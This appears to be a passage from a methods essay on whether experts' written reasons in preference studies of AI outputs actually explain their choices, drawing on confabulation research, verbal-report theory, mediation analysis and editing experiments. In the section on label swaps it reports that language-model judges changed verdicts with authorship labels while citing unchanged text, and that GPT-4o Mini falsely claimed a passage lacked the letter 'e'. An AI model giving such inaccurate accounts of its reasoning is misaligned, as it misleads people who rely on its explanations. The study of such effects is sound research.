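When an expert cites accuracy in the model's favour, the odds of choosing the model are multiplied by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Citing clarity multiplies them by e^2.8, or about 16. If the expert finds the reference more accurate but the model's output clearer, the log-odds are −0.6 + 2.8 = 2.2, a 90% chance of choosing the model. These estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of about 1.3 to 4.2 for the clarity coefficient and about 0 to 1.2 for the accuracy coefficient. Both intervals would be wider if a few coders had written all the rationales.

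Researchers should leave out codes that only restate the choice. In the study by Tan and colleagues, 52% of the comments from participants who correctly accepted a real receipt were brief statements, such as that it looked like a real receipt. None of the 46 comments from participants who wrongly rejected a real receipt were of this kind. A code for such statements, like a code for "B is better overall" in a preference study, would predict the judgement almost perfectly without explaining it.

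Even a specific reason can correlate with a choice only because the writer had to justify that choice. Swapping the authorship labels changed the judging model's choice in 1,899 of the 5,846 cases that Haverals and Martin coded. At least one criterion switched from supporting one text to supporting the other in 96% of those cases and in about 1% of the rest. This is good evidence that the codes captured which text a rationale supported, but because the models chose first and explained afterwards, it is not good evidence that the stated reasons caused the choices.

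## Whether stated reasons explain the choice

People, like models, may choose first and find reasons afterwards. To judge whether a rationale explains a choice, it helps to separate the reason the coder states, the considerations the coder was aware of while deciding, and the feature of the outputs that caused the choice. A feature caused the choice if changing that feature alone would have changed the choice.

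Suppose a nurse compares two leaflets on wound care and chooses leaflet A. She writes that A is more accurate, because she thinks nurses should judge accuracy. While reading, she was mostly aware that B's chatty tone annoyed her. But she would still have chosen A if B had been formal, and she would have chosen B if it had listed numbered steps, as A did. The numbered steps therefore caused her choice, although she gave accuracy as her reason and was mostly aware of tone.

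The nurse may believe the reason she gave, and A may be more accurate. But if B's writers relied on that reason and corrected their facts, she would still prefer A.

### Explaining a choice after making it

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking passers-by which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

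The paper also reviews earlier experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their descriptions of themselves did not. In one, people who were afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound was fake and stayed steady whenever a snake appeared. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who thought the sound was just noise, but didn't report being any less afraid of snakes.

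Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When people explain a judgement, they mostly rely on general ideas about what causes such judgements, as an outsider would. Their explanations can still be right, provided the real cause was noticeable and is something people expect to matter. For example, an accountant who rejects a budget because the total is wrong will probably say so, but one who rejects it because it appeared on the left of the screen probably won't give that as the reason.

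In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested how well people can explain a choice they never made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times per person, they used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in at most 26% counting later suspicions. In the other trials, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. These explanations sounded about as confident and specific as those for real choices.

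People who explain why they chose a swapped photograph can't be giving a true account of their original choice. A confident, detailed rationale is therefore weak evidence that a coder has identified the cause of their choice, although the experiment doesn't show that people's explanations of their real choices are also false.

Giving reasons can also change the preference itself. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the tasters, with an average correlation of 0.55. For students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler argue that people asked for reasons concentrate on qualities that are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones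 that determine how much they like something.

Many expert studies, including *GDPval* and the study of Reddit answers, require experts to give reasons for their choices. An expert who knows they must explain their choice may favour an output whose advantages are easy to describe.

### When reports are more trustworthy

Ericsson and Simon (1980) give the best-known defence of verbal reports in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They accept that people are often wrong about their motives, but argue that accuracy depends on what researchers ask and when. People can report information they were paying attention to, especially if they say it aloud while doing the task. If asked about something they never paid attention to, such as the effect of an object's position, they have to infer an answer rather than remember one.

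By this standard, the usual request for a rationale is risky, because coders answer it after choosing and must give a cause instead of a memory. Ericsson and Simon warn that people may not have access to the reasons for what they do. It would be safer to ask coders to think aloud as they compare the outputs, or to ask them immediately afterwards what they remember noticing in that pair. A general question at the end of the day, such as "How did you choose?", would be worse, because the coder would have to summarise dozens of half-remembered decisions.

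Ericsson and Simon also put more trust in specific reports. If someone says they solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals, that is weak evidence that they did. If they immediately name goals that fit the problem, they probably remember them. Similarly, "B is inaccurate" could be a guess about why the coder disliked B, whereas "B puts the assassination in 1915" shows that the coder saw the date, though not that the date decided the choice.

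*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises Nisbett and Wilson's review as selective and argues that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. It also objects to their inference that participants probably have no special access to the causes of their behaviour if they explain it no better than observers do. A participant who remembers the real cause may give the same answer as an observer who works it out.

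### Do these results apply to experts?

The participants in these experiments judged stockings, faces and jam, for which most people have no explicit standards. None of the experiments asked professionals to compare work in their own field. A lawyer comparing contracts has learned what to look for and how to describe it. Even on Nisbett and Wilson's account, experts should explain their choices better than lay people if they have better ideas about what makes work good. A lawyer would also be much more likely to notice swapped contracts than a student would be to notice swapped photographs.

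Ericsson and Simon point out that mental processes become automatic with repetition, which leaves fewer steps to report. An editor with 20 years' experience may dislike a paragraph before she knows why. Experts also know more reasons that sound respectable, so they can defend almost any choice. An expert's reasons therefore probably deserve more trust when they concern something the expert had to check, such as a clause or a calculation, than when they concern an overall impression.

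The creative-writing study by Chakrabarty and colleagues illustrates how hard it is to tell whether stated reasons explain a choice. In their written reasons, the trained readers often picked out the same words. In one comparison, two of the three criticised the same metaphor about uncooked spaghetti. Both had clearly noticed it, but writers with similar training would also share ideas about bad prose. Each might have disliked the passage for some other reason and then looked for a metaphor to justify that reaction.

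### The same feature, praised and criticised

When Haverals and Martin swapped the authorship labels on two passages, the language models judging them often changed their choices, and their reasons changed too. GPT-4o Mini praised Queneau's science-fiction passage as imaginative when it was correctly labelled as his, but called it absurd and hard to relate to when it was labelled as AI-written. GPT-4o Mini also defended GPT-4's failed attempt to write without the letter "e" by claiming that the passage had left the letter out.

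The researchers measured how often such reversals occurred when a model used the same criterion under both sets of labels. Arguments about formal rules switched to supporting the other passage in 30.1% of these cases. The rates were similar for wording and fit with the genre, and about one in four for naturalness. They were lower for novelty (13.1%) and clarity (9.0%), perhaps because Queneau's passages were so plainly unconventional, and sometimes so hard to read, that the labels had less effect on the argument.

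Some of these reversals must be random, since a model can give different answers to the same question. But random reversals should favour the passage labelled as human about half the time, and 85–97% of these reversals did, depending on the criterion. If random reversals split evenly, they would make up 6–30% of the total, and the labels would account for the rest.

The finding that stated reasons reversed applies only to models. Labels also swayed people, but the people gave no reasons, so it is unknown whether their reasons would have reversed. The paper's abstract refers to "evaluators" in general, so readers could think the result covers people.

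The experiment is strong evidence that models' stated reasons can leave out a cause of their verdicts. The verdicts changed with the labels, but the models justified them by citing the texts, which hadn't changed.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

A coder can also give a sincere reason but be mistaken about where it came from. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording makes people overlook errors. They had five models of the time, including Llama 2, write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They instructed the models to sound authoritative and persuasive in some outputs, and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers, who didn't see these instructions, then marked each output for various kinds of error. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves.

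| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures exclude cases where the model refused the request. The researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive outputs as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported fewer than a third as many, even though they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

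The researchers checked at most about 60 outputs in each style and acknowledge that their own judgements weren't strictly unbiased, so the assertive outputs may not have contained more errors. But even if the true error rates were equal, the crowdworkers should have reported similar rates for both styles.

A crowdworker who prefers an assertive output and writes "no factual errors" may well believe it, without realising that the tone helped make the output seem accurate. Subject experts should be harder to fool. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained annotators would reduce the problem, but they didn't test this.

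Another of their results suggests that a low opinion of an output can lead people to find errors in it. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an output that a model had written for a different request. Being irrelevant doesn't make an output's facts wrong, but crowdworkers reported factual errors in these outputs more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people formed an overall opinion first, and that it influenced how they judged each kind of error. If experts do the same, a complaint about accuracy may result from the preference it is supposed to explain.

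### What a mediation analysis can establish

Researchers can also measure features of the outputs and see which ones correlate with the choices. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that, before the models were fine-tuned, trained readers were less likely to choose passages with higher scores on Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. They then looked for features that might explain this, including cliché density, the percentage of a passage's words that belong to clichés. They counted only clichés that Claude Opus 4.1 had listed and two of the researchers had independently accepted.

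Mediation analysis can estimate how much of the association between detector scores and readers' choices runs through cliché density. Researchers multiply the strength of the link between detector scores and cliché density by the strength of the link between cliché density and choices among passages with the same detector score. For trained readers, the result was 16.4% of the association before fine-tuning. If a high detector score reduced the log-odds of choosing a passage by 2, a reduction of about 0.33 would run through cliché density and the other 1.67 would not. Cliché density and two other features together accounted for 25.4% of the association.

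A mediation analysis assumes that one variable affects a second, which in turn affects a third, but it can't show that this order is right. Here the order is doubtful because readers never saw the detector scores. It is more plausible that clichés both raised the scores and put readers off, and the arithmetic would be the same in that case. The paper is also inconsistent about the order, placing clichés between the detector score and the choice in its text, but the detector score between clichés and the choice in a figure.

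The analysis also can't separate the effect of clichés from the effect of whatever tends to accompany them. Passages full of clichés may also have overwrought metaphors and needless explanation, and readers may have objected to those. The researchers didn't vary the number of clichés while keeping the rest of a passage the same. They classed the analysis as exploratory, so it is better suited to suggesting an explanation than to confirming one. Even if the causal interpretation is correct, clichés explain only about a sixth of trained readers' aversion to detectable AI writing.

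After fine-tuning, the share fell to 1.3%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning had reduced the artificial features of the writing rather than just hiding them. But Pangram flagged only one of the 30 fine-tuned passages (3%). With so few high scores, there was almost no aversion left to explain, so the share is hard to interpret.

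### Tests of whether a reason caused a choice

The most direct test of a stated reason is to edit the feature it names and see whether choices change. Suppose experts say they reject a model's essays because of clichés. Researchers could replace the clichés with plain wording and randomly assign experts to compare either the original or the edited essay with the same reference essay. If experts choose the original over the reference in 60 of 200 judgements and the edited version in 90 of 200, the edit raised the preference rate from 30% to 45%. If the judgements are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 6 to 24 percentage points.

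The edit must not change much else. Removing clichés could also shorten an essay or improve its rhythm, so a third group should see a version in which the researchers reworded a similar number of ordinary phrases instead. Asking a model to rewrite the whole output is riskier because it can change more. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound cautious, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, so they had to exclude refusals.

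*GDPval* provides a rough test of whether experts' stated reasons explain their choices. Experts had blamed formatting for many of GPT-5's losses, and its preference rate rose when a prompt made it inspect its files. This supports the experts' explanation, although inspecting the files may have led GPT-5 to correct other faults too.

An editing experiment shows the average effect of a feature, but not whether the feature decided any particular coder's choice. Researchers can get closer to showing that by checking whether the edit has more effect on coders who had complained about clichés in other essays. If it affects all coders equally, the complaints are probably a poor guide to which coders mind clichés.

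A test that takes less work is to predict choices left out of the analysis. Researchers could use a coder's rationales on 50 pairs to estimate how much that coder cares about accuracy, detail and clarity. Someone else would then rate these qualities in 20 new pairs, and the researchers would use the ratings to predict the coder's choices. Using the coder's own rationales for the new pairs would make the test too easy, because a rationale usually reveals the choice. In the creative-writing study, the researchers flagged readers for possible exclusion if their explanations contradicted their choices. Excluding those readers would make explanations and choices match more closely.

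The predictions should also beat a simple rule, such as always picking the longer answer. In the study of Reddit answers, that rule matched experts' choices 68% of the time, so rationale codes that predicted 70% of choices would add little. Codes that predicted 85% would be useful, but they still might not identify the cause of the choices. If accurate answers also tend to be better organised, a coder who only cares about organisation will look like one who cares about accuracy.

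To learn whether asking for reasons changes the choices, researchers can randomly assign some coders to give reasons and others only to choose. Suppose the coders who give reasons choose the model's output in 186 of 300 judgements (62%) and the others do so in 156 of 300 (52%). The 95% interval for the difference is about 2 to 18 percentage points. This would show that the request affected choices, but not whether the reasons were true. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues can't test for this effect because all its readers had to give reasons.

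Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of outputs and another group do so after checking them for errors. The second group's ratings were more closely related to the errors, which the researchers attribute to the checking. But that group also reported the errors, and someone who dislikes an output may both report more errors and rate it lower, which would strengthen the relationship even if checking had no effect. Comparing the groups' average ratings is fairer. Human reference outputs ranked third of five among people who only rated quality and last among those who had checked for errors, but the averages differed between the groups by no more than 0.13 on a five-point scale.

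### Using rationale codes without a causal claim

A study that runs none of these tests can still report the reasons experts gave, for example that "experts cited formatting in 40% of the comparisons the model lost." Writing that "formatting caused 40% of the model's losses" makes a causal claim, which implies that the model would have won those comparisons with better formatting.

Rationale codes can also show what experts noticed, if the rationales are specific, and whether two experts disagree about the facts or about their importance. They are useful for deciding which features to edit first in an experiment. If experts often mention missing sources and rarely mention tone, it makes sense to test sources first, though experts may be unaware of the effect of tone or reluctant to admit it.

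A stated reason can be worth acting on even if it had nothing to do with the choice. Suppose a lawyer rejects a model's contract because its style irritates her, but says she rejected it because one clause is invalid. That isn't why she rejected it, but if the clause is invalid, it still needs to be fixed.
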